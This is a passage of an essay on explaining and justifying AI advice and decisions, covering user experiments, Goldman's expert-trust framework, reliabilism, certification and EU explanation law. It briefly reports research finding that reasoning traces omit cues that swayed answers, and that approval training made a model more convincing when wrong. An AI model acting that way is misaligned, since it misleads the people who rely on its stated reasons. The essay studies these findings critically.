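A justification can be sound even if the system reached its answer in some other way, but faithfulness still affects how easily a reader can spot a mistake. If a model's answer depends on the reasons it states, a wrong answer will usually come with a false premise or a bad step, which a careful reader might find. If something else determines the answer, the model may be able to argue equally well for a right or a wrong answer, and the ratio of r to w then moves towards 1.

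Many current models write out a long "reasoning trace" before they give an answer. Researchers can test the trace's faithfulness by adding a cue to the question, such as a note that an expert prefers answer B. If the cue changes the model's answer but the trace never mentions it, the trace has left out something that influenced the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite research showing that models are not always faithful to their traces, and that a correct trace is only loosely connected with a correct answer. They add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary instead of the trace.

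Their own experiment suggests that lay readers can't tell which text better reflects how a model reached its answer. High-school graduates judged an AI's answers to science and mathematics problems from a competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. Most of the problems were too hard for them to solve. Some read the model's trace, while others read an argument for the answer that a different model had written afterwards. Participants rated the argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the trace.

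### Two opposed arguments

If a one-sided argument hides what counts against an answer, showing the other side could help. Palod and colleagues tested this with an AI whose answers were right half the time. People who saw only the answer accepted 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw arguments for and against it accepted 67.7% and 46.9%, so the two-sided arguments appeared to help people both accept right answers and reject wrong ones. With one-sided arguments, acceptance was 74.0% for right answers and 58.0% for wrong ones. Palod and colleagues call such arguments "persuasive but not informative", which is harsher than their figures support, because acceptance rose more for right answers than for wrong ones. Each group had only 25 people, so small differences may be due to chance.

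In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 crowd workers to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check, and GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict on 78% of them. Participants who read its one-sided explanations were 87% accurate when the explanation was right and 35% accurate when it was wrong. Those who read arguments on both sides were 73% accurate on the claims GPT-3.5 had explained correctly and 56% accurate on the others. Another group, which read Wikipedia passages with no AI verdict, scored 79% and 54% on the same two sets of claims.

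The table gives the shares of right and wrong answers that participants accepted in three of these studies. The last column gives the probability that an accepted answer is right, calculated with Bayes' rule and assuming the system is right 80% of the time.

| Study and material | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Chance that an accepted answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues: conversation, unsure students | 76% | 82% | 79% |
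| Jones and colleagues: conversation, confident students | 84% | 57% | 85% |
| Palod and colleagues: answer only | 60% | 54% | 82% |
| Palod and colleagues: one-sided argument | 74% | 58% | 84% |
| Palod and colleagues: reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 85% |
| Palod and colleagues: both sides | 68% | 47% | 85% |
| Si and colleagues: claim only | 61% | 51% | 83% |
| Si and colleagues: one-sided explanation | 87% | 65% | 84% |
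| Si and colleagues: both sides | 73% | 44% | 87% |
| Si and colleagues: Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 87% |

Some of Si and colleagues' participants never saw the AI's verdict, so their rows show how often they happened to agree with it. None of the results reaches 92%. Compared with no reasons, one-sided arguments add about two percentage points and two-sided arguments about four. The reasons in these experiments carried only a little information.

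Two-sided arguments also lead people to reject more right answers than one-sided explanations do. At the rates Si and colleagues measured, two-sided arguments produce more correct judgements than one-sided explanations only if the system is right less than 60% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right 78% of the time, and people's overall accuracy was about 69% with two-sided arguments and 74% with one-sided explanations. Both groups would have done better by accepting every verdict. Two-sided arguments might still be preferable if following wrong advice is much more dangerous than rejecting right advice.

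Results on debate need the same caution. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after either a debate between two AI systems or advice from one. Those who saw a debate were more accurate and less likely to abandon a correct belief. The benefit was clearest for people who already accepted the scientific consensus, and weaker for sceptics. However, the single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, far more often than a usable medical system would. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also reports that debate helps human judges.

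### Reasons a lay reader can check

People resisted wrong verdicts about as well with the Wikipedia passages as with two-sided arguments, and they lost fewer right answers. Checking the passages took two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for an explanation. Adding the AI's explanation to the passages seemed to undo part of the benefit. Accuracy on the claims that the AI got wrong fell from 54% to 43%, though with 16 people in each group this is only suggestive. A designer who wants people to check the evidence might show it before the argument.

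People who had only an explanation sometimes caught a mistake because the explanation contradicted itself. In one example, GPT-3.5 called a claim about a man's death and burial false and then gave details that confirmed it. Such contradictions accounted for about 41% of the correct judgements made despite a wrong explanation. Readers may not have this sign to rely on for long, since after Wen and colleagues trained a model on approval, it became more consistent when it was wrong.

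The statin patient could check her own details and the arithmetic in a justification, but she would find it harder to notice if the system had left out a reason against the drug. A fixed format might reduce that problem by requiring every statin justification to state how many women in 100 would benefit, how many would be harmed, and the best reason for refusing. The system could then no longer mention only the facts that suit its recommendation, which the Florida court was able to do. The patient still couldn't detect an invented number, but a pharmacist would know where to look for it.

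## Relying on track records and institutions instead of reasons

People often follow advice without judging the reasons for it. Most airline passengers couldn't follow an engineer's calculations, but they know that planes rarely crash and that inspectors check them. If the statin patient could rely on an AI system in the same way, it would matter less that she can't tell a sound justification from a false one.

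Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson, or "novice", can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. The problem goes back at least to Plato, in one of whose dialogues Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from an impostor. John Hardwig argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, because she lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replies that she can have reasons of a different kind. For example, she may not know why a statin would help her, but she may have evidence that her cardiologist has good reasons for recommending it.

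### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

A novice can judge whether to trust experts by looking at their arguments, whether other experts agree with them, and their credentials, interests and track records. All five have a counterpart for AI systems.

An expert's arguments are hard for a novice to use, because most of their premises are claims that only other experts can check. Goldman thinks a novice can still learn something from a debate between experts. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. He warns that speed and polish are unreliable signs of expertise, because a well-coached witness can have both. A chatbot can reply fluently to almost any objection within seconds, so a patient learns very little from the fact that it replied.

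Agreement can also mislead. Suppose she asks two AI systems whether to take a statin, and both recommend it. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to work out how much the second answer adds. If H is the claim that she should take the drug, and X and Y are the two recommendations, her odds on H should be multiplied by

[ P(X | H) / P(X | not H) ] × [ P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H) ]

Suppose an undecided user consults two AI systems, each right 80% of the time. The first recommendation makes the odds 4 to 1, or 80%, that it is right. If the second system agrees and makes its mistakes independently, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. If it always repeats what the first one says, the odds stay at 4 to 1. Goldman compares such a source to a guru's blind follower, whose agreement adds nothing however many followers there are. Two chatbots that learned from the same web pages are probably somewhere in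 between. If the second agrees in 90% of the cases where the first is right and 60% of those where it is wrong, its agreement makes the odds 6 to 1, or 86%, but the user has no way of finding out how often the second agrees in either case.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it makes an illegitimate assumption. Coady agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea. The arithmetic for a system that merely copies another is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how often real experts or chatbots resemble copies.

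Credentials for an AI system include a regulator's approval, a hospital's decision to adopt it and a doctor's recommendation. Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement among experts, since experts award them. It also matters what use they approved the system for. A hospital may have approved a system for its cardiologists, who would notice a missing detail. That approval is little evidence of how well the system works for a patient at home who forgets to mention a medicine.

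Interests are often easier for a novice to discover. In a study Goldman cites, 38% of economic analyses of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions when non-profit organisations funded them, compared with 5% when drug companies did. The patient could ask who paid to test the statin system and whether its owner profits from statin sales. She would find it much harder to detect a bias that everyone in the field shares.

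Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence. He argues that she can use them, even though checking whether an expert was right appears to require expertise, because a claim she can't assess at one time can be obvious to her later. In 2001, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't.

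Statin advice is a harder case, because the patient can't tell from her own later health whether it was right. She needs figures for large groups of women, which researchers have to collect. A system released this year also has no ten-year record. Researchers can give it the medical records of women who were 58 ten years ago and compare its estimates with what happened to them, although smoking habits and treatments may have changed since. Goldman suggests that novices can extend some trust from proven experts to the people they train, but extending trust from one version of an AI model to the next is risky, because a new version can make mistakes the old one didn't.

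### Computational reliabilism

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply a similar idea to medical AI. Under their theory, computational reliabilism, people are justified in believing an algorithm's results if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They imagine a system called dose-AI, which calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff can be justified in believing that a dose is right because dose-AI is reliable, even if nobody can follow how it works.

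Those who favor relying on track records and institutions doubt that transparency could justify trust in an opaque model. The software that explains the model is also an algorithm, and usually an opaque one. A doctor who sees a heat map needs a reason to believe that it shows what the model did. If that reason comes from other software, she needs a reason to trust that software too.

Durán and Jongsma take four indicators of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

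- *Verification and validation*: developers compare the program's results with known solutions (verification) and with experimental data (validation).
- *Robustness analysis*: they check whether a result reflects the important features of the model or is a by-product of some simplification.
- *A history of successful and unsuccessful use*: people have built and run similar systems, and know how well they worked.
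- *Expert knowledge*: specialists have judged the system and approved it.

The theory therefore requires more than a good test score. As Buijsman (2026) points out in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, a program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces might do well on a technical test and still fail, because experts know that the shape of a face is not a reliable sign of criminality.

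In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning in general and calls it "externalist", the philosophical term for the view that a belief can be justified by something the believer isn't aware of. Two patients might each read that their risk is 12%, one from a reliable system and the other from a careless imitation with the same screen design. On a simple externalist view, only the first patient is justified in believing the figure, even though neither could say which system is reliable. That may be a correct account of justification, but it doesn't help either patient choose a system. They need evidence of reliability, which is the problem Goldman started with, and at least three of the four indicators can be assessed only by specialists.

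Durán and Jongsma were writing mainly about doctors, and they don't claim that reliability settles what to do. In one of their examples, an algorithm detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups believe the algorithm and put safety first. Durán and Jongsma's *Response to our reviewers* likewise discusses computational reliabilism as necessary but not sufficient for trust.

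### Medicines nobody fully understands

The best-known argument for this position comes from medicine. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors often can't explain why a treatment works, so it is unreasonable to demand explanations from AI. According to Buijsman, London is mainly concerned about harm to patients. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because it is easier to understand, more diseases will go undiagnosed and more people will have unnecessary tests.

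The history of breast surgery lends this argument some support. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, an operation that removes the breast and much of the tissue around it, because they believed that removing more tissue made cancer less likely to return. Patients could understand this explanation, but clinical trials later showed that it was wrong.

Babic and colleagues make a similar point about paracetamol. People have relied on it for decades, although researchers still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. Babic and colleagues attribute this trust to the institutions around a medicine, such as the trials it has to pass, the agency that approves it and the doctors who recommend it. The agency's values matter too. If the public believed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no interest in protecting patients, its approval would reassure nobody. They conclude that people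 can trust an AI system they don't understand if it is justifiable as well as reliable.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan, writing in 2020, considered three reasons for requiring AI systems to be interpretable and rejected all of them. Buijsman summarises her replies:

| Reason for requiring interpretability | Krishnan's reply |
|---|---|
| People need a justification for believing the output | A sufficiently reliable process provides one |
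| People need to detect discrimination | Statistics on how the system treats different groups reveal it, and developers can correct it without understanding the model |
| People need to reconcile the output with their own judgement | They only need to know which features the system considered |

The second reply is strong. An auditor who wants to know whether a system underestimates risk for Black women needs to compare thousands of estimates with outcomes, because one woman's case would not be enough. The third reply is the weakest, at least for lay people. Experiments have found little benefit from telling people which features mattered, as Buijsman also notes.

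Critics have attacked the comparison with medicines. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that aspirin works the same way from year to year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. Cinà and colleagues add that although doctors accept unexplained treatments, it would be better to know why they work. Researchers could also use explanations to reject a medically implausible model before spending money on a trial. Cinà and colleagues argue that developers don't have to choose between testing a system and explaining it.

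This last reply is fair to developers, but it doesn't give the patient anything new. If a company used explanations to find and remove a fault, she would benefit through a better test result, without having to see the explanations.

### When an average hides a group

A track record can be accurate for a group of patients and still badly mislead one of them about her own risk. In the invented figures for the statin system, 490 of 4,000 women with an estimate of 12% had a heart attack or stroke, which closely matches the estimate. But 3,600 of these women might have had no family history of early heart disease, and 360 of those (10%) had a heart attack or stroke. Of the 400 with a family history, 130 (32.5%) had a heart attack or stroke. The 12% estimate would then be far too low for a woman whose father had a heart attack at 45.

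Reliability can also vary between places and over time. Durán and Jongsma themselves note that Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that learns to diagnose more serious cancer in people who live near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm keeps giving the same diagnoses. Patients then have tumours removed that would never have harmed them. Nobody notices, because a patient who recovers after an unnecessary operation looks like one the operation saved. Véliz and colleagues say that only randomised trials, which compare similar groups of people who do and don't get a treatment, can reveal such a mistake.

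Trials have a milder form of the same weakness. Cinà and colleagues note that trial participants often don't resemble ordinary patients and that trial results can quickly go out of date. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote sees this as a reason to care about opacity, which can make it harder to ensure that a model will work outside the setting where it was developed. A doctor who knew that the algorithm relied on postcodes would have a reason to check it after the factory closed.

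Defenders of track records can propose reporting results separately for different groups, which helps up to a point. The patient belongs to many groups, and the more closely a group resembles her, the fewer women it contains. With 4,000 women and a rate of 12%, chance could move the result by about one percentage point either way. With 200 women it could move the result by about 4.5 points, so the true rate might be anywhere from 7.5% to 16.5%, and with 20 women the figure would be almost useless.

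### The parole hearing

Some philosophers think that even a perfect track record would leave some questions unanswered. Defenders of Justifiable AI imagine a parole hearing at which an extremely reliable psychiatrist predicts that a prisoner will reoffend. If the board refused parole and told the prisoner only this, she and her family would not be satisfied. They would want to know how it could be true that she is still dangerous. If the board released her, the public might want to know how it could be true that she is no longer dangerous.

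The example shows that people want more than reliability, but a reliabilist can accept that. The board may owe the prisoner more than the psychiatrist's record, even if that record justifies the board in believing the prediction. The prisoner has a lot at stake, has no choice about accepting the decision, and may have something to say in reply.

The statin patient is in a different position because she decides for herself. She might accept the 12% because the system has a good record, as she accepts the result of a blood test. But that record is not enough to justify the recommendation, because correct estimates cannot show that she would rather take a daily tablet than live with the risk. Véliz and colleagues worry that an opaque system can hide such value judgements, for example about how much pain is worth enduring for a longer life. Durán and Jongsma answer that the system should offer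 several treatments with their risks and side effects, so that doctor and patient can choose among them. A system can do this while its calculations remain opaque, but someone has to make sure that the list is complete.

### Judging the certifier

If the patient relies on an agency's approval, she has to decide whether to trust the agency. She could look for a body that supervises the agency, but then she would have to judge that body too. Goldman thinks the chain can end in track records that novices can check for themselves. Once people confirm that some experts get things right, they have grounds for trusting those experts' opinions of other experts.

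Relying on a certifier also gives the patient less to check. She can't evaluate every piece of advice she receives, but one agency may assess thousands of products, and journalists, courts and rival experts can monitor it. She can find out whether the agency has ever withdrawn an approval and whether the companies it inspects pay its costs, without knowing any cardiology.

Relying on track records and institutions currently works better for medicines than for AI advice. Drug agencies have long histories, and most people have taken medicines that these agencies approved. Someone who opens a chatbot at home may not know whether any outside body has tested it for questions like hers. A seal of approval is also easy to imitate, and a novice who doesn't know the genuine certifiers could be reassured by an invented one. Goldman describes his conclusions as a cause for "neither elation nor gloom",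 and admits that a novice will only occasionally be able to establish the track records of experts who disagree.

### Why an accurate system may not lead to good decisions

The argument so far depends on the assumption that people will benefit from a system that is usually right. Buijsman rejects this assumption, arguing that a person normally makes the final decision and may use the system's output badly.

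Buijsman cites an experiment in which Schemmer and colleagues asked people to identify fake hotel reviews. Participants gave an answer, saw the answer of an AI that was 86% accurate, and could then change their own. They earned extra money for correct answers. He writes that their accuracy was 55.5% without the AI's help and 53.9% with it, because they kept their original answer 72% of the time when they disagreed with the AI.

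Stubbornness can't fully explain those figures. If people who were right 55.5% of the time had switched to the AI's answer in a random 28% of disagreements, their accuracy would have risen to about 64%. For their accuracy to fall instead, they must have switched mostly when the AI was wrong, or the AI must have been less than 86% accurate on the reviews they saw. The result is therefore better evidence that people can waste good advice than of how much they usually waste.

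In the other main study Buijsman cites, people relied on the system too much. Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates with help from an AI. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, and they spent less time and clicked on less. Experienced recruiters did better than inexperienced ones with the weaker system but worse with the stronger one, apparently because they insisted on thinking for themselves. In a third study, business consultants used GPT-4. They performed 40% better at inventing products, which the model did well, but their answers were 23% worse on business problems for which it lacked important information.

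A good track record can make people careless. In an experiment by Spatola, people solved puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who got only answers relied on it more, and kept relying on it after its accuracy dropped. A patient who trusts a system because of its record could similarly fail to notice when it becomes less accurate.

Buijsman concludes that even people who care only about results have a reason to want explanations. His evidence shows that accurate advice doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, but it gives weaker support to the claim that explanations help people use advice better. He accepts that current explanation methods have done little to improve this, and he relies on a few studies in which researchers designed explanations specially for the task. He also grants that if an opaque system leads to better results in practice,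 his argument about outcomes gives no reason to reject it. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* defends interpretability on different grounds, arguing that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't.

### Decisions that a person can explain without the AI

Buijsman's solution is to give AI a different role. If a person can explain the final decision without mentioning the system, it matters much less that the system is opaque. He gives three examples:

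- *Sepsis*: the AI suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish between them. Doctors then decide whether the patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from test results they know how to read.
- *Breast screening*: a radiologist and an AI examine each scan separately, and the hospital calls a woman in for more tests if either of them finds something suspicious. In a Swedish study, this detected cancers better than the usual two radiologists and saved time.
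- *Insurance claims*: the AI approves straightforward claims. An employee assesses all the others without seeing the AI's opinion, so every person whose claim fails has someone who can explain why.

The designs have drawbacks. An extra test after a false alarm can frighten a woman and waste a hospital's time, and doctors who always let a system choose the tests may forget how to choose them. But in each case a mistake by the AI leads to a further check or a payment, and a person makes the decision that could do the most harm.

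A statin system could work this way too. It might flag that the patient's blood pressure reading is two years old, suggest a new one and ask whether any close relative had a heart attack before 60. Her doctor could then enter the answers into an ordinary risk calculator and explain the resulting recommendation to her in full. Nobody would need to know why the AI asked those questions. The people who rely on AI most, such as a patient with no doctor to consult, would benefit least from this approach because they would get a useful list of questions but no decision.

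### What a certificate would have to contain

Someone who uses the system alone would need a published record that she can interpret, and a single accuracy figure would not be enough. Among women with a 12% risk, a worthless program that told all of them they would not have a heart attack or stroke would still be right 88% of the time.

Buijsman describes proposals for transparency about a whole system. These would cover the system's goals, how designers turned those goals into technical requirements, how well the system meets them, its biases, and how well human oversight works. A certificate of this kind for the statin patient would have to be more specific. The details in the table are invented.

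| What the certificate states | Example | What she can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Version and date | Version 3, tested in March 2026 on medical records from 2014 to 2024 | Whether the results apply to the system she is using |
| People in the test | 4,000 women aged 55 to 60 with no previous heart disease | Whether they were like her |
| Estimates compared with outcomes | The system estimated 12%, and 490 women (12.3%) had a heart attack or stroke | Whether the estimate was right on average |
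| Results for smaller groups | 10% without a family history of early heart disease, 32.5% with one | Whether the average is wrong for her |
| Effect of using the system | A randomised trial compared its users with people who used an ordinary risk calculator | Whether following the advice does any good |
| Value judgements | The system recommends a statin above 10%, a level set by a panel of doctors and patients | Which part of the advice she can reasonably reject |
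| Testers and funding | A university hospital ran the tests with public money, and the maker could not block publication | Whether the testers had a reason to flatter the system |
| Limits and expiry | Not tested on people who take other regular medicines; valid until March 2028 | When to stop relying on it |

The fourth row would be the most useful to a woman with a family history, because it would show her that the estimate of 12% is far too low. The fifth row would be the most expensive to produce, and a company might be tempted to leave it out. Good estimates don't prove that the advice helps, since people may ignore it or take the wrong drug.

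Publishing these figures would not ensure that people use them well. In an experiment by Yin and colleagues that Buijsman describes, people who were told a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, and those who were told 60% still agreed 75% of the time. A certificate should therefore also tell the patient what to do with the information. She can follow an instruction such as "If a parent, brother or sister had a heart attack before 60, do not use this estimate; ask a doctor" without understanding the statistics or the model.

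## What people are owed when a system decides about them

The statin patient can ignore advice she doesn't trust, but someone who is refused a loan or loses her job because of a system's output can't ignore the decision. She needs to know whether it was wrong and, if so, how to get it changed. Philosophers disagree about whether she has a right to an explanation, to a justification or to neither. The law in Europe and the United States gives her some right to both.

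### Vredenburgh's right to explanation

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers, and used its results to help decide whom to dismiss. The model was complex and its maker kept the details secret, so dismissed teachers couldn't find anyone to tell them why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how anyone could justify evaluating people by a measure they couldn't explain. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) uses her question to introduce a moral argument for a right to explanation.

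The right to an explanation protects what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to influence the rules they live under, plan how to meet them, and hold decision-makers accountable for mistakes. These abilities matter most in institutions that have power over people and that people can't realistically avoid, such as courts and welfare offices. Private firms can count too if they control something people need, such as credit.

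Vredenburgh thinks institutions owe people two kinds of explanation, both simpler than a detailed account of how each decision came about. A "normative explanation" states the relevant rule and the main reasons for having it or for applying it in this case, which makes it a justification in the sense used here. A "causal explanation" describes what people would generally have to do to get the outcome they want. For a loan, it would describe what makes borrowers more likely to repay, whereas a counterfactual explanation would give information about the model.

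She uses the case of Kyle Behm to answer the objection that evidence of unfair treatment would be enough. Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him after a personality test. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw that the tests might discriminate against people with such a condition. His father complained to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family, and they would have learned very little from "red". Similarly, applicants rejected because of their credit scores may not know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one. They need to know why the employer uses the score before they can see what is wrong with that reason.

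Sometimes people need to know only the rule a system applies to see that its decision is wrong. The Australian government used an algorithm to detect overpaid benefits, and it spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year. Suppose a fruit picker earned A$26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six. The algorithm would assign him A$1,000 for every fortnight, including 13 in which he had no income, and could calculate that he owed money. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people with seasonal work could recognise the mistake without seeing any code.

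Many rules are harder to follow, so Vredenburgh wants institutions to provide free experts as well. When Indiana tested automated decisions about welfare, people received notices containing only the words "failure to cooperate". Previously, a caseworker could have told them which document or signature was missing. An expert who handles many cases can also notice a pattern that no single applicant could see. Vredenburgh suggests that AI systems could do this job when less is at stake in each decision, but applicants would then have to judge another system's reasons.

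### Whether an automated system has reasons

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can provide the explanations that a right to explanation would require. In her account, people want explanations so that they can check whether a decision was fair, control what happens to them, and judge whether a system harms society. One way to explain a decision is to identify a difference-maker, a factor without which the decision would have been different.

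Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history. From this difference-maker, the factor that decided the outcome, she can learn what to change but not whether the refusal was fair. To judge fairness, she needs to know why loan history counts. It might count because it shows that someone borrows responsibly, or only because wealthier people tend to have it. Taylor argues that an opaque system may not reveal even its difference-makers, and that asking it for reasons may make as little sense as asking a cloud why it rained on you. The company behind the system may have reasons, but it often keeps them secret.

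Taylor therefore proposes judging systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is reason enough to object to it, however it works. This approach works well for regulators, who can compare thousands of decisions. It is much less useful to the mortgage applicant, who can't learn from statistics about other people whether the bank made a mistake in her case or what she could do next. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well outcomes can serve each of the intended purposes of explanations.

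Her argument is also stronger against demands for a model's own reasons than against Vredenburgh's proposal. The bank's managers chose to use the model and can be asked to defend that choice. They may be able to say only that people without a loan history default more often, but that would still be a reason, and the applicant could reply that relying on it penalises people for never having needed to borrow.

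Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg reject the right more broadly, arguing in *No right to an explanation* (2025) that it does not exist in most cases or for most kinds of explanation. According to a summary by MINT Research, they consider a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, though they accept that explanations can sometimes serve important purposes.

### A right to justification

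Babic and colleagues conclude that a right to a justification is what really matters to people affected by automated decisions. They apply this to hiring, social care and loans as well as to the kidney queue. In another of their cases, a hospital uses a model to predict when patients will die. Telling a patient how the model made its prediction would not settle whether the hospital should have given her such disturbing news.

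A justification may also have to cover how a policy changed. Babic and colleagues extend their example of the hospital that treats the sickest patients first by imagining that it switches to treating the poorest first to correct a racial imbalance. Even if the final totals looked balanced, patients could object that the hospital changed its rule halfway through. The hospital would have to tell them about the switch and defend it.

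Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that fairness, trustworthiness, planning and the ability to contest decisions depend less on knowing how an algorithm works internally than on understanding why its decision is correct. Their disagreement with Vredenburgh is smaller than it sounds, because her normative explanation also consists of reasons why a rule or decision is appropriate.

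However, her version ties those reasons to the rule the institution uses. A hospital could give excellent reasons for treating the sickest patients first while its software ranked patients by past spending. The reasons would be sound, but they would justify a different policy from the one the software applied. A patient can challenge a misapplied rule only if somebody tells her truthfully what the rule was, so she needs some explanation as well as a justification.

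### What affected people ask

In *Information that matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2025) interviewed 24 people with little or no experience of AI, each about either the Austrian system for rating job-seekers or a wristband that monitors older people and raises an alarm if they fall. Participants included job-seekers and retired people, as well as employment counsellors, care workers and a doctor. They had half an hour to ask a researcher questions of their own choosing before voting on whether to adopt the system.

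Participants asked 69 questions about the context of the systems, such as who would be responsible for them and what would happen after they were introduced. Eighteen of these were about the intention behind a system, mostly the job-seeker system. People who saw high risks tended to ask about intentions, while those who saw low risks asked more about how the system worked. Eleven of the 12 people who considered the wristband voted for it. Of the 12 who considered the job-seeker system, five voted for it, six voted against it, and one gave no clear vote.

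Questions about intention are hard to place on either side of the philosophical debate. One counsellor requested a justification by asking, "What is the benefit for society?" Another participant wanted to know how anyone had come up with the idea of using GPS, which is a question about the motives of the people behind the system. Neither a feature attribution nor a good argument for the wristband would answer it. People may care about motives because they can't check the system themselves and have to decide whether to trust the institution.

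Participants felt more confident about their decisions after hearing the answers, but they struggled to judge how well they understood the systems. The study was small, and participants were asked whether a system should be introduced. Someone who has just been refused support might care more about her own file than about the employment agency's intentions.

### What the law requires

Laws use words such as "explanation", "reasons" and "basis" without following the philosophers' distinctions. The table classifies five legal rules by what they require in practice.

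| Rule | What it mainly requires | Whether a layperson must be able to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | An explanation of an automated decision | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI system's role and of the decision | In effect, since it must be "clear and meaningful" |
| Public bodies' duty to give reasons | A justification based on law and facts | It varies, and courts may assume a reader who knows the case |
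| US notices of refused credit | A short explanation | The wording is usually simple, but it need not show why a factor counted |
| US exemption for clinical decision software | The basis of a recommendation, which can include both | No, a health professional must be able to review it |

### A €10 phone contract

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

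Legal scholars long disputed whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The regulation uses the word "explanation" only in a recital, a part of the text that helps courts interpret the binding articles. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that the right exists.

The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet counted against her. But the information the company gave her, including her score, showed that her credit standing was very good. The company also told her that certain social and demographic data had received "equal weighting". She could see without any training that a very good rating was hard to reconcile with the refusal, but she couldn't find out which account of her credit was true.

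An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the company should disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that would receive the same value. The expert thought it should also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

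The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, so a merely plausible explanation of the score would not satisfy the ruling. The explanation must also be simple enough for the person to use, which can conflict with faithfulness. The ruling rejects the easiest ways to avoid this conflict, such as handing over a formula that hardly anyone can read.

The woman still receives mainly an explanation. Suppose the company tells her that she would have got the contract if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. She would know what had counted against her and could correct a wrong date, but she would not know why a recent move made her unlikely to pay €10 a month. The court wanted the explanation to help her contest the decision, but the right of access doesn't require the company to show that its criteria are good.

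A company can't avoid these duties just because another business makes the final decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that the court held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company that wants to protect its method as a trade secret must take the matter to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. The authority can examine material that the applicant couldn't interpret or isn't allowed to see.

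### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR leaves a gap when a person makes the final decision with substantial help from AI, and Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly fills it. Article 86 covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including systems used in hiring, education, credit and public benefits. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and she believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

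Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, an employer might have to tell an applicant that software ranked her 40th of 200, that a manager interviewed only the top 20, and that her lack of recent experience lowered her rank. This would show her how much the manager relied on the software. The "main elements of the decision" might include some of the employer's reasons, but the article doesn't clearly require the employer to show that the ranking was fair. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

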